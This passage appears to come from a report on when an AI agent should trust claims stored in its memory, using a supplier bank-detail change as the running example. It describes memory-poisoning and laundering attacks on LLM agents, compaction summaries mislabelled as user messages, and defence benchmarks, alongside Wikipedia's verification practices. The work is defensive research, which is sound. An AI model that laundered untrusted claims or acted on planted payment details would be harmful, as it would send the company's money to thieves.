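| Does it apply to this invoice? | Unknown, since it may concern another branch of the supplier |

A signature therefore supports the claim only to the extent that false notices lack one. Suppose the supplier signs every genuine notice, and 5% of false notices have a valid signature because of typing errors or stolen keys. The likelihood ratio is then 20, which raises the probability that the new number is right from 0.3 to 0.90. The probability would reach the 0.95 required for a payment only if fewer than about 2.3% of false notices had a valid signature.

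A company can use a simpler check inside its own memory system. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends using a secret key to compute a code from each sensitive record when the agent writes it and again when the agent reads it. If the codes differ, someone has altered the record in between. AWS lists catching memory poisoning among the benefits, but the check detects poisoning only when an attacker edits a stored record. If the agent itself copies a thief's account number from a web page into memory, that record gets a valid code.

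*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) makes the same point about memories that the agent signs. If an agent summarizes a malicious page and saves the summary, the agent's signature on it is genuine. In the paper's tests, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of memory poisoning. In six simulated banking tasks with a deliberately vulnerable set-up, the attack succeeded every time, whether the agent used signatures or no defence.

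### A camera that signed a fake photograph

C2PA is a standard for attaching signed records of origin to pictures and other media. In August 2025, Nikon (2025) released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs, and promoted the service as a way to make images more credible. Nikon confirmed a flaw on September 4, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). A mode that combines several exposures could include an image from elsewhere, and the camera would sign the result as its own photograph. Adam Horshack, the photographer who discovered the flaw, later used it to get a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

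The cryptography worked as intended. The camera held the right key, and the file did not change after signing, but the signed record of the picture's origin was false.

Nikon suspended the service and invalidated every certificate it had issued since the launch, so honest photographers lost their proof of origin too. The available checking tools still accepted the fakes, because by default they did not look up whether Nikon had withdrawn a certificate. Cameras that stayed disconnected from Nikon's online service could also keep signing new pictures. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) noted that the feature was still in beta, so a mature product might do better. But an agent that relies on a certificate should check whether it is still valid each time it uses the claim, because the certificate may have been withdrawn since the agent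 promoted the claim.

### Malicious packages with genuine build records

Packages on npm, a registry for JavaScript code, can carry *build provenance*, a signed record of which source code and which automated process produced them. In May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from the software project TanStack within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malicious versions carried valid build provenance. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes that month's attack as the first to produce malicious npm packages with valid provenance.

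SLSA (2026), the project behind the standard for these records, explains that code from an outside contributor ran with TanStack's own permissions and tampered with stored files that the release process later reused. The attackers' code then ran inside the release process, took the temporary credential that identifies the process, and used it to publish the packages. The attackers did not need to forge the records, which correctly named TanStack's repository and release process, so a user who checked for exactly those names would have accepted the packages.

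Several reports said the packages had met SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA replies that npm's provenance meets only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and authenticated records. Level 3 also requires that builds cannot affect one another or reach the signing credentials, which would have blocked this attack. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but it concedes that checking the records cannot help once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted process. The best clue was that both release runs had failed, yet packages had appeared while they were running.

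In August, attackers published ten malicious versions of another npm package, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reported a similar attack in September.

Build provenance is still worth checking because it stops impostors, who can't produce a record from the real repository. For stronger evidence, SLSA suggests *rebuilders*, independent parties who build the same source code on their own computers. If the build is reproducible, a package tampered with during the build will differ from the rebuilt copy. A matching copy independently confirms the build, though both copies would contain any malicious code already in the source.

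### Labels that follow a claim

For the many claims that nobody has signed, an agent can use an *origin label*, a mark that records the channel a claim came through. The program around the language model sets the label when the agent writes the claim to memory. It bases the label only on the channel, such as the user's message box, an authenticated tool or a web page, and ignores any statement in the text about its source. The supplier's page gets the label "untrusted", even if it includes the words "verified by your finance department".

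Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, proved a limit on any system that sees only text and not who wrote it. Let p<sub>L</sub> be the probability that the system allows a payment to the account in a notice when the supplier wrote the notice, and p<sub>A</sub> the probability when an attacker did. Then:

p<sub>L</sub> − p<sub>A</sub> ≤ TV

Here TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of text the system might read in the two cases. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of genuine notices must accept at least 85% of forged ones. A thief who copies the supplier's format exactly can bring the distance close to 0, and a better prompt or model will not then separate forged notices from genuine ones.

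Labels also have to survive rewriting. The basic rule is that anything derived from untrusted content stays untrusted. It comes from computer security research of the 1970s. In 1977, Kenneth Biba proposed that a program working with trustworthy data should not read less trustworthy data, and that a program working with less trustworthy data should not write to a more trustworthy store. An agent that reads the web can't obey the ban on reading, so designs for agents let it read but lower the label of whatever it writes as a result. Dorothy Denning's work on *information-flow control*, from 1976, arranges trust levels in an order and tracks how data of different levels may combine. For an agent's memory, this gives:

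label of a new claim = lowest label among the claims it was derived from

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to each claim separately, so that one sentence from a web page doesn't make a whole summary untrusted. The system then compares the claim's label with the risk of the proposed action. Outside content is enough to justify looking something up, but a purchase requires a claim that the user has confirmed.

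Xu and colleagues found that a low attack success rate can hide the loss of labels. In one test, where a small model consolidated the memories, only 8% of attacks led to an unauthorized action, but 99% of the resulting memories presented outside content as the user's own history, established procedure or confirmation. In another test with the same model, 97% of attacks succeeded when it was asked to mention sources in the text, compared with 87% when it was not. No attack succeeded when the program kept the labels in separate fields and checked them before each action.

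### Three ways to launder a claim

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, builds on both Biba and Denning and gives the fullest account of how an attacker can get rid of a bad label. It describes three forms of laundering:

- **Self-summarization.** The agent rewrites the supplier's page in its own words, and the note looks like the agent's own knowledge.
- **Trusted-tool echo.** A tool that the agent trusts, such as the company's document search, returns a copy of the page, and the result looks as reliable as the tool.
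- **Manufactured corroboration.** The attacker puts the same account number on several pages, so that it seems widely confirmed.

Louck calls a defence *malleable* if an attacker can use such steps to raise a claim's standing without the real consent of a trusted party. Scores based on wording are malleable because the agent's summary sounds harmless. Lineage is malleable if the link from the summary back to the page can be lost.

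In Louck's own system, TMA-NM, claims from the user or a trusted tool may support an action, the agent's own notes may only inform it, and untrusted claims cannot support it. A summary inherits the lowest label among its sources. Because the system can't inspect a tool's internal workings, it gives the tool's output the lowest label among its inputs. Repetition by untrusted sources does not make a claim more trusted.

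### When an untrusted claim may support an action

A system that stopped there would never pay a supplier that had really changed banks. Louck therefore adds *elevation*, a form of promotion. Before any consequential action, the program goes through these steps:

1. It takes the value that matters for security from the proposed action, such as the account number in a payment.
2. It looks for untrusted memories that led the agent to this value. If there are none, it allows the action.
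3. If there are some, it counts the independent trusted parties that confirm the value. With at least two, it elevates the memories and allows the action.
4. Otherwise, it looks for a fresh authorization from the user for this exact action. If it finds one, it uses up the authorization and allows the action.
5. If none of these conditions holds, it refuses.

Two confirmers count as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no shared data source. A company's supplier register and a bank's confirmation service would qualify, while two services from one vendor would not. Louck recommends requiring two confirmers for routine, reversible actions and more for large payments or permission changes. The riskiest actions should always require the user's authorization.

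The authorization is a single-use token that covers the tool, the value, the amount, a one-time number and the time. If the account number changes after the accountant approves the payment, the token no longer matches and the payment fails. Unlike a plain "OK" button, the token also lets the accountant pay one invoice to the new account without making the account number trusted for the next one.

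When a change of bank is genuine, the company's register will still contain the old number, so the agent can't use it to confirm the new one. The agent will probably have to ask the accountant, whose answer is only as reliable as the phone call she makes to check the number.

The program counts confirmers only when an untrusted memory is involved, so step 2 as written allows a payment to an account number that the language model invented. It also allows the payment if an attacker takes over a single trusted tool and that tool supplies a false number directly. Louck acknowledges that a fully compromised tool is the main remaining risk.

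### What the model checker proved

Louck described the system in TLA+, a language for specifying how a program may behave, and used a *model checker*, which goes through every state the specification can reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirmers. The security condition requires two independent trusted confirmers or a fresh authorization before an untrusted claim can lead to a consequential action.

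The checker proved that the condition holds in all 3,270 reachable states when the program labels claims when they are written and elevates them by the rule above. The condition fails without those labels, and it fails under any rule that depends on wording or on links that an attacker can break. In the checker's counterexample, the agent stores an untrusted claim, paraphrases it and acts on it.

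Such a small model might miss problems that appear only in a larger one. Louck therefore had the checker start from every state that satisfies the condition and some basic consistency requirements, including states the system would never reach, and confirm that no single step leads to a violation. An argument by hand extends this to any number of memories and sessions, but the unlimited case still lacks a complete machine proof.

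The proof shows that the rule is sound in the specification, which assumes that the labels are correct and that paraphrasing can't change them. It doesn't show how often a real program would label claims correctly.

### How the rival defences did

Louck then tested the system on MEM-INV-Bench, a benchmark of simulated payments, purchases, settings changes and data transfers. The test used eight models from last year or earlier, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Louck compared the system with a content-based score, a lineage rule modelled on MemLineage, and a *capability* rule modelled on CaMeL and Fides, which track untrusted data within a session. Louck's version of the capability rule treats memory as clean. The table gives percentages pooled across the models.

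| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Content score | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Lineage | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Capability | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The lineage rule stopped manufactured corroboration but not the other two forms of laundering. TMA-NM's rate of zero comes from 192 attempts at each kind of attack, so the true rate on this benchmark could be as high as 2%. Each action in the last column needs the user's confirmation, which adds protection but also work for the user.

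Tuning did not fix the competing defenses. Louck varied the cut-off of a language model that judged whether memories were malicious. The model stopped every laundered attack only at a cut-off that blocked every action. When it allowed all legitimate actions, 25.9% of the attacks succeeded. A stricter lineage rule, which refuses whenever the origin is unclear, cut the success rate of self-summarization attacks from 78% to 0%. But 74% of tool-echo attacks still succeeded, and the rule blocked all legitimate actions with unclear origins.

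Labels stored outside the text also survived when Mem0, a real product, consolidated the memory. Attacks succeeded in 50% of undefended runs and in none with TMA-NM, while both versions allowed 95 of 96 legitimate actions. The program kept the labels and the count of confirmers separately from the claims, so Mem0 could rewrite the claims as freely as it did in Kwon's tests without altering either.

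To see which parts of the system mattered, Louck removed them one at a time. Without origin labels, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence: 44% for blatant attacks, 28% for disguised ones and 22% for attacks written with knowledge of the system. Without elevation, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell from 96% to 77%. Removing the tamper-evident log of decisions changed neither attack success nor task completion, since the log is meant for later investigation.

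The 19-point drop directly measures how much performance is lost when nothing can ever leave quarantine. Its size depends on how many of the benchmark's tasks relied on outside information, so the drop could be far larger for a company whose suppliers send everything by email.

### Compromised confirmers

Elevation moves much of the risk to the parties that confirm the information. Louck tested this with three models by letting the attacker control some of the trusted parties, which then confirmed the false value. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The plain version counts trusted parties, and the full version also checks whether they belong to the same administrative domain.

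| Compromised parties | Confirmers needed | Plain version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two in separate domains | 2 | 67 | 67 |
| Two in the same domain | 2 | 67 | 0 |
| Two in separate domains | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The full version stopped the attack in the third row because its records showed that the two parties shared a domain. It cannot detect an unrecorded connection, and confirmers with separate origins can still make the same mistake.

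Raising the threshold also sends more actions to the user, because fewer values have enough confirmers. Louck did not measure how often two independent trusted sources exist for a routine action. If such pairs are as rare in ordinary office work as in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, the accountant will get most of the requests, and the system's safety will depend on how carefully she reads them.

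### When the label is wrong

All of Louck's guarantees depend on correct labels, and widely used agents have already got them wrong. When a conversation grows too long, a coding agent replaces the earlier part with a summary written by a language model, which is called *compaction*. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and found that the agent had filed the summary as a message from the user every time. A program that labels claims by position would then give the user's authority to anything in the summary, including text from a stranger's web page.

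They tested the consequences with Progent, a defence that works out from the user's request which actions an agent may take. In one scenario, the user gives the landlord's account number, and the agent then reads a notice that gives the attacker's account number instead. After the conversation is compacted into a summary, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. When Progent read the summary, its rules allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model writing the rules and 59% with another. When Progent read the user's own words, its rules never allowed that payment. In a further test, the agent completed the payment to the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

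TMA-NM, which was not tested here, would label such a summary as the agent's own work at best. But the software around the model has to set that label, and two leading products set it in a way that would mislead any defence that relied on it. In October, OpenAI changed Codex's automated reviewer to attribute summaries to the assistant.

Fei and colleagues' remedy combines labels with cryptography. The program computes an authentication code for each user message on arrival and preserves the message word for word through compaction. The agent reads the summary, but the defence uses only the authenticated messages. In 40 simulated attacks, the agent took none of the attacker's actions while reading the summary. With the codes alone, an attacker could still replay an old message with its valid code, and this worked in all 76 conversations tested. The full version therefore also authenticates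 the order and number of the messages, so that nobody can repeat an old instruction or drop a cancellation.

A missing label does less harm than a wrong one if the program treats unlabelled claims as untrusted. When Xu and colleagues removed the source from 20% of records, no unauthorized action succeeded, but the agent completed only 81% of legitimate actions. When they forged user confirmations at a rate of 10%, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. Wrongly marking 10% of actions as low-risk let 11.2% of attacks succeed.

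### What the zero leaves out

TMA-NM controls actions such as payments, but it doesn't stop a false memory from influencing an answer. Louck reports that biased answers remained common under every defence, including this one. If the accountant asks which account the supplier uses, the agent may give the thief's number along with a note that it came from a web page. If she then types that number into a payment request, it arrives through the user's channel with a trusted label. None of the three forms of laundering that Louck tested covers a claim that passes through a person in this way.

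Louck also created the benchmark and the versions of the rival defences tested on it. The lineage rule trusts a memory whenever its link to an untrusted source is missing, and the laundering attacks remove that link, so the rule's failure follows largely from the set-up. In Ouyang and Hou's tests, MemLineage itself stopped every attack, including one in which the agent's own summary laundered the claim. Those tests used a scripted simulation, so they don't show much about real agents either. Each system stopped every attack on its designers' own benchmark, so an independent comparison would be more useful than either result.

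Louck did reproduce four attacks that other researchers had published. They succeeded in 38.2% of runs without a defence and in none of the 1,152 runs with TMA-NM. This is better evidence, although Louck still adapted the attacks to the benchmark. That last result is unsurprising if the labels are right, because the program rejects every untrusted value that lacks confirmation. The agent could still do much of its legitimate work, which is more informative.

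### Which memory did the agent use?

Step 2 of Louck's rule requires the program to identify which memories led the agent to a value. In the main benchmark, the set-up supplied this information. In the supporting tests across attack styles, Louck matched the text of memories against the action. An attacker could evade this matching by disguising the value. An agent might also assemble a value from several harmless-looking fragments.

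Conventional software has an established method for this problem, *taint tracking*, which follows untrusted data from one memory location to the next. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains why the method doesn't carry over to AI agents. A language model paraphrases, summarizes and translates, so its output may share no words with the input. Untrusted text can also affect which action the agent chooses without supplying any of the values used in it. A web page that claims the supplier's discount ends today might make the agent pay early, even though the account number and amount came from trusted records. The paper's tool, NeuroTaint, audits records after the agent has acted, so it can't stop a payment.

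MemLineage estimates the influence instead. Each new memory gets a weighted link to every memory that may have shaped it, and the untrusted label passes along links above a chosen threshold. The weights can come from a second language model or from other methods. In one of Ouyang and Hou's simulations, the first link had a weight of 0.9 and each further link was 0.7 times as strong, so the fifth had a weight of about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.30, the label would not pass along that fifth link. They recommend 0.10 or less for chains of that length, but a low threshold also passes the label to memories that the untrusted text barely affected.

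*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) presents a benchmark in which an auditor asks a question about an agent's action, such as where one of its values came from, and a system has to find the earlier steps responsible.

Until such methods are reliable, a program can cautiously assume that every memory in the model's context influenced the action. But once the agent had read one web page, almost everything it wrote would be untrusted. Xu and colleagues use a narrower rule, in which the program compares the exact value in the proposed action with the values recorded for each memory. If several match, it uses the least trusted match. This works well for account numbers, which have to appear in the payment digit for digit, however the agent rephrases the text around them. A belief such as "this supplier is usually flexible about deadlines" gives the program no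 exact value to match in the actions it affects.

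## Wikipedia's practice of publishing sourced claims and correcting them later

Signatures, origin labels and waiting periods all keep a claim out of use until it passes some check. Wikipedia mostly publishes claims before checking them. Volunteers can add a sentence to almost any article, readers see it at once, and anyone may challenge it later. An invoice agent that worked like this would start using the supplier's new account number immediately and change it back if somebody objected.

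### A published source instead of proof

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check every statement in an article against a reliable published source. Quotations, and anything an editor has challenged or is likely to challenge, need a citation to a source that directly supports them. Whoever adds or restores a statement must show that it is verifiable. Once that person has cited a source in good faith, anyone who wants to remove the statement has to name a specific problem, such as an unreliable source.

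*Verifiability* differs from truth. Editors may not add a statement without a published source, even if they are certain it is true, and a well-sourced statement can be false because its source is wrong. The policy used to express this as "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth", which some people took to mean that Wikipedia was indifferent to truth. Wikipedia's explanatory essay *Verifiable but not false* rejects that reading, and editors can agree to leave out a sourced statement.

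As a rule for promoting claims, verifiability mainly tests where a claim came from. This suits strangers who can't judge one another's expertise, because they can agree on whether a newspaper printed something, and anyone can repeat the check years later. The rule is stricter for exceptional claims, which need several high-quality sources. It is also stricter where a mistake would do more harm, so editors should immediately remove contentious statements about living people that lack a good source.

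The policy allows a company's website as a source for facts about the company if the facts are not unduly self-serving and do not concern anyone else, and if there is no reasonable doubt that the page is authentic. The supplier's account number would therefore qualify if the page belonged to the supplier, but the agent doesn't know whether it does.

### Tags, ratings and limits on new editors

An editor who doubts an unsourced statement can delete it or tag it "citation needed". The tag keeps the statement but adds a warning, much like saving an agent's memory with a qualifier. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, argued in 2006 that editors should aggressively remove unsourced information instead of tagging it. His objection applies even more strongly to agents, because the models in Kwon's tests often acted on a claim despite an "unverified" tag.

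Since 2018, editors have also kept a list of sources they have repeatedly debated, with ratings that range from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted". A good rating does not make every claim from a source acceptable. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023) found that the median lifetime of references to risky sources was more than two thirds shorter in the year after the sources joined the list than in the year before. Some of that drop may come from the debate that led to the rating, but a shared list saves editors from arguing about the same source on every page. Similarly, when a source's grade changes, an agent could apply the change to all the claims it holds from that source.

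Wikipedia limits who may edit some pages. Under its protection policy, *semi-protection* blocks edits from unregistered users and accounts that are not yet confirmed, normally those less than four days old or with fewer than ten edits. A stricter level requires an account to be 30 days old and have 500 edits. Under *pending changes*, new and unregistered users can still edit, but most readers don't see their edits until a reviewer approves them.

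English Wikipedia uses pending changes, a feature that holds some edits for review before most readers see them, on only a small percentage of pages. An agent could similarly hold every change to a supplier's bank details for review but accept changes to its opening hours immediately.

### When 17 editions reviewed edits first

In some other language editions, trusted volunteers review newcomers' edits to most articles. Software called FlaggedRevs publishes trusted users' edits immediately and holds the rest until a volunteer approves, corrects or reverses them. In the German edition, an account becomes trusted automatically after 300 edits, if at least 30 of them include a comment explaining the change.

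Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 editions that adopted the system. They compared the 12 months before adoption with the 12 months after, allowing for each edition's existing trend. They counted an edit as low-quality if another editor reversed it. They measured each change in standard deviations of that edition's own monthly figures so that large editions would not dominate the results.

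| Who made the edits | Change in low-quality edits that readers could see | Change in all edits |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered users | −1.78 | −0.63 |
| Users making their first edit with an account | −1.76 | about 0 |
| Returning registered users | −0.35 | −0.29 |
| Everyone | −1.27 | −0.32 |

The falls of 1.78 and 1.76 standard deviations are very large, since a monthly count that dropped from one steady level to another halfway through the two years would change by about 2. They are also nearly automatic, because reviewers now reverse bad edits before readers can see them. The share of edits that other editors reversed did not clearly change, so the system hid bad edits without noticeably improving the edits people made.

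The effect on contributors was smaller. Tran and colleagues treat the drop in unregistered users' edits as not significant after correcting for multiple tests, but the p-value in their table is 0.003, which is below their corrected threshold of 0.00625. It seems safer to assume that review put off some of these users. Newcomers were also slightly less likely to return. Among those who registered and whose first edit was not published, the estimated share who came back within 60 days was 67% before adoption and about 2% lower afterwards. The study could easily have missed changes smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

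In the newsletter review *Readers prefer ChatGPT over Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2023), a reader comments that the Finnish edition, one of the 17, shows edits before anyone reviews them. The study's average therefore combines editions with different rules on showing unreviewed edits. Bayer also describes a 2018–2019 experiment in which the Hungarian edition stopped hiding unreviewed edits. The share of damaging edits rose by only two or three percentage points, but their number rose by more because unregistered users made more edits overall. This is another sign that hiding edits discourages some people from editing, including some who would have made good edits.

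The delay depends heavily on the number of reviewers. When Tran and colleagues wrote, the German edition had 19,994 reviewers and took a median of two hours to review an unregistered user's edit. The Russian edition had 2,422 reviewers and took more than 13 days. A company that copies this system for its agents' memory could get either result, so before it starts holding claims for review, it should estimate how many its reviewers can handle.

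### How long false statements last

*Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) examined 21,218 hoax articles that editors had found and deleted from the English edition. Trusted editors check new articles, usually within an hour of their creation, in what Wikipedia calls a patrol. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of the patrol and 92% within a day, while about 1% lasted more than a year.

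A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. As with malicious software packages, hoaxes that survive early checks tend to be harder to catch. The sample excludes undiscovered hoaxes, so the real share of long-lived ones is probably higher. They also attract few editors. *Hoaxpedia* (2024) found that most edits to hoax articles come near the beginning of an article's life, when editors check new pages, and near the end, when they discuss deletion.

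Patrols don't check every sentence added to an existing article as thoroughly as they check new articles. Experiments with planted errors have had mixed results. In an early test, the professor Alexander Halavais added several false claims to Wikipedia, including one that a Disney film had won an Oscar for editing. Volunteers removed all of them within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006).

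The philosopher P. D. Magnus found a much lower correction rate when he added small fibs to articles about dead philosophers. He tried to keep editors who found one fib from finding the others, since editors who catch a bad edit often check the same user's other edits (The Scholarly Kitchen, *48 hours on wikipedia*, 2008). In 2022, he repeated the experiment for *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (Magnus, 2023), adding 33 fibs one at a time from various internet addresses. Editors corrected 12 of them (36%) within 48 hours, the same rate as in the first experiment. Magnus then removed the rest himself, so nobody knows how long they would have lasted. None of the fibs had a citation, so the policy would have allowed any editor to delete them immediately.

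One case from the first experiment shows how much the challenging of a claim can depend on who happens to read it. Magnus's *Fibs in the Wikipedia* lists a claim that David Hume wrestled with local sportsmen in Bristol. It stood for almost 52 hours, until a vandal filled a few sentences of the article with obscenities. The editor who repaired the damage marked the wrestling claim "citation needed" two minutes later.

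A longer experiment by Gregory Kohs suggests that many such errors would have stayed. His false information lasted for weeks or months in 63% of 30 articles, according to a blog post by Durusau (2015), *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist*.

Errors with a respectable citation can last for years. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) traced 1,181 citations of scientific papers that journals retracted before or after Wikipedia cited them. In 71.6% of cases, the Wikipedia article needed a correction, and the median time to correction was 3.68 years. The researchers counted only corrections in the article's main text, not warnings in the reference list.

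Wikipedia citations to retracted papers were corrected sooner when a bot had flagged them, and later when many other papers cited the retracted paper. Correction times also varied by field, with a median of 228 days in the physical sciences, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026).

Readers who judge only the text also miss many hoaxes. Kumar and colleagues showed people a hoax next to a genuine article and asked which was the hoax, without letting them search the web or follow links. Participants were right 66% of the time and tended to trust whichever article was better formatted. A program that also considered the author's editing history and how often other articles mentioned the subject was right 86% of the time.

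### Citation loops

An error on Wikipedia can acquire a respectable citation without anyone intending it. Somebody adds a false sentence without a source, a journalist repeats it, and a later editor cites the journalist's article as its source. The news site Inverse calls this "circular editing" and "citogenesis". Similar circular reporting made one set of forged papers look like the findings of several governments.

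In July 2008, a student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also called a "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up as a joke. The name stayed in the article for six years and spread to several newspapers, one of which Wikipedia later cited as a source, according to Wikipedia's article on its own reliability. Unlike a nickname, which can become real if enough people use it, a false account number stays wrong however often it is repeated.

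To prevent such loops, the verifiability policy forbids editors to cite Wikipedia, websites that copy it, or publications that rely on it. The rule is hard to enforce because journalists seldom mention that they took a detail from Wikipedia. But an editor can check the article's public history to see whether the sentence was already there when the newspaper printed it.

An invoice agent could start a similar loop within a company. Suppose it enters the new account number in a draft list of suppliers, and a colleague copies the list into the company's supplier register. A week later, the agent finds the number in the register, which it trusts, and takes this as confirmation that the number is correct. To avoid this, the agent has to record when it first stored the number and where it sent it. It should treat any later appearance as a possible copy of its own work unless someone can show that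 the number came from a separate source.

### Rules for AI-written text

Publishing first works only if editors can check text about as fast as others add it. Language models have made this harder because they can produce a plausible article in seconds, while an editor still has to open and read each citation. According to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a post by Wiki Education, English Wikipedia had banned AI-generated images and the use of generative AI in talk-page discussions by the end of 2025. It also had a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch.

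On March 20, 2026, editors replaced that guideline with a much broader rule that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content. The vote was 40 to 2, according to Information Age. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that problems with AI text were overwhelming editors. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that the German edition had already adopted a more comprehensive ban, with support from almost two thirds of voters.

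Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) describes two exceptions to English Wikipedia's rule. Editors may use a model to translate articles. They may also use one to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, if a person reviews the changes and the model adds no content.

In most agent memories, a language model writes the entries and rewrites them during consolidation, which this rule forbids. A developer can't realistically ban the model from writing, but could adopt the copyediting exception and let it shorten a record without adding anything. The developer could also keep the original passage beside the new version, in case the model drops a word such as "probably".

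### Readers and reversals that an agent may not have

Wikipedia can publish sourced claims and correct them later because many people read its articles, anyone can see who changed what, and an editor can easily restore an earlier version. An agent's private memory may have no readers. Other agents that consult it won't necessarily catch its errors, because models answering from shared memory usually repeat an uncontested false belief. In the blog post *It took me years to write it* (2023), Magnus recalls an observation by Jim Hendler that Wikipedia became more acceptable partly because its community changed its practices. Magnus adds that a system like ChatGPT doesn't have a culture and practices in the same way.

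Correcting an error later also repairs less for an agent than for Wikipedia. The agent can quickly restore the supplier's old account number, but this does not recover a payment already sent to a thief, and the agent may have copied the new number into other records that also need repair.

The earlier threshold formula can show how much reversal matters. Let k be the average share of the loss that the company avoids because somebody notices the mistake in time and undoes it. The loss from trusting a false claim falls from L to (1 − k)L, so the agent should accept the claim when:

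p > (1 − k)L/((1 − k)L + G)

With L = 19 and G = 1, the threshold is 0.95 if nothing can be undone, 0.66 if k is 90% and 0.16 if k is 99%. For a false number in a draft that the accountant always reads, k might well be close to 99%. For a payment, if the bank returns the full amount whenever the company reports a mistake within 48 hours, and the company notices 36% of its mistakes by then, the same share of Magnus's fibs that Wikipedia's editors caught in that time, the threshold falls only to 0.92. The new account number, with a probability of 0.3, would qualify only if k were above about 98%.

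### The case for accepting claims first

Even so, accepting a claim provisionally lets the agent use it, which can reveal whether it is false. A user who sees the agent propose the wrong meeting time will usually correct it within minutes, but nobody will object while that time is still in quarantine. For claims like this, acceptance with open challenge may well produce a more accurate memory than a long wait, though it will also cause a few small mistakes.

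Holding new claims for review also delays corrections. If an unregistered reader of the Russian Wikipedia fixed an error, the median wait of 13 days applied to the fix too, and readers saw the error in the meantime. Similarly, an agent that quarantines the supplier's new number keeps relying on the old one, which may now be wrong. Often both claims are doubtful, and the older one shouldn't be trusted just because it is older.

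Openness also attracts knowledgeable contributors. Tran and colleagues cite research suggesting that contributors are more motivated when their work appears immediately, and their own earlier work found valuable edits by users of Tor, an anonymity network that Wikipedia blocks from editing. Avieson, in *Editors, sources and the go back button*, credits Wikipedia's openness, sourcing rules and easily reversed edits for its reliable health information during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Facebook, YouTube and Twitter struggled with misinformation. But the pandemic articles had far more readers and editors than most, so they show what the method can do under the best conditions.

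An agent can get some of these benefits by showing its provisional claims to people likely to notice mistakes. Whenever it uses such a claim, it can show the source, the value the claim replaced, and a simple way to object. Program code should prevent the agent from using these claims in any action the company can't undo. In the supplier's case, the agent could put the new account number in a draft payment but not send the money.

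## Withdrawing a belief that was promoted in error

Wikipedia's editors can usually undo a bad edit in seconds, which makes it much less risky to publish edits before checking them. Even strict promotion rules let some false claims through, and the harm depends on how soon somebody withdraws them. Suppose an agent uses each of its claims once a week. A strict rule promotes ten false claims that nobody finds for a year, so the agent relies on them 520 times. A looser rule promotes 30, but the company withdraws each after a single use, so the agent relies on them only 30 times. The looser rule does less harm if every wrong use is equally harmful. But if all the harm comes from the first use of each claim, as when the agent emails a confidential file to the wrong address, the strict rule is better because it leads to ten such errors instead of 30.

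*Retraction* means withdrawing trusted status from a claim and from whatever the agent derived from it. Someone has to notice the error, find every summary, conclusion and action that depended on the claim, and prevent the claim from regaining trusted status.

### What deleting one record leaves behind

People often learn that a claim is false only after it has done harm, and they may still not know which of the agent's memories was responsible. *MemAudit* (2026) ranks an agent's memories after a harmful action. It estimates how the outcome would have changed without each memory and looks for memories that fit poorly with the rest. Removing the most suspicious ones substantially reduced the success of attacks in two tests.

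If the supplier phones to ask why it hasn't been paid, the company knows which claim to withdraw, but by then the agent may have rewritten that claim several times. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a run on long dialogues in which a language model wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Deleting the original message leaves such memories in place. The deleted text can also survive in backups and unused parts of the database, and version 2.2.1 of Mem0 copies it into a history table when a memory is deleted.

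Searching for the false account number will miss notes that rely on it without containing it, such as "pay April's invoice the same way as March's". *MemCut* (2026) found a similar problem with facts that follow from a chain of relations between people and firms. After cleanup, these were the easiest facts to recover in 12 of 16 set-ups, perhaps because the evidence for them shares few words with the deletion request.

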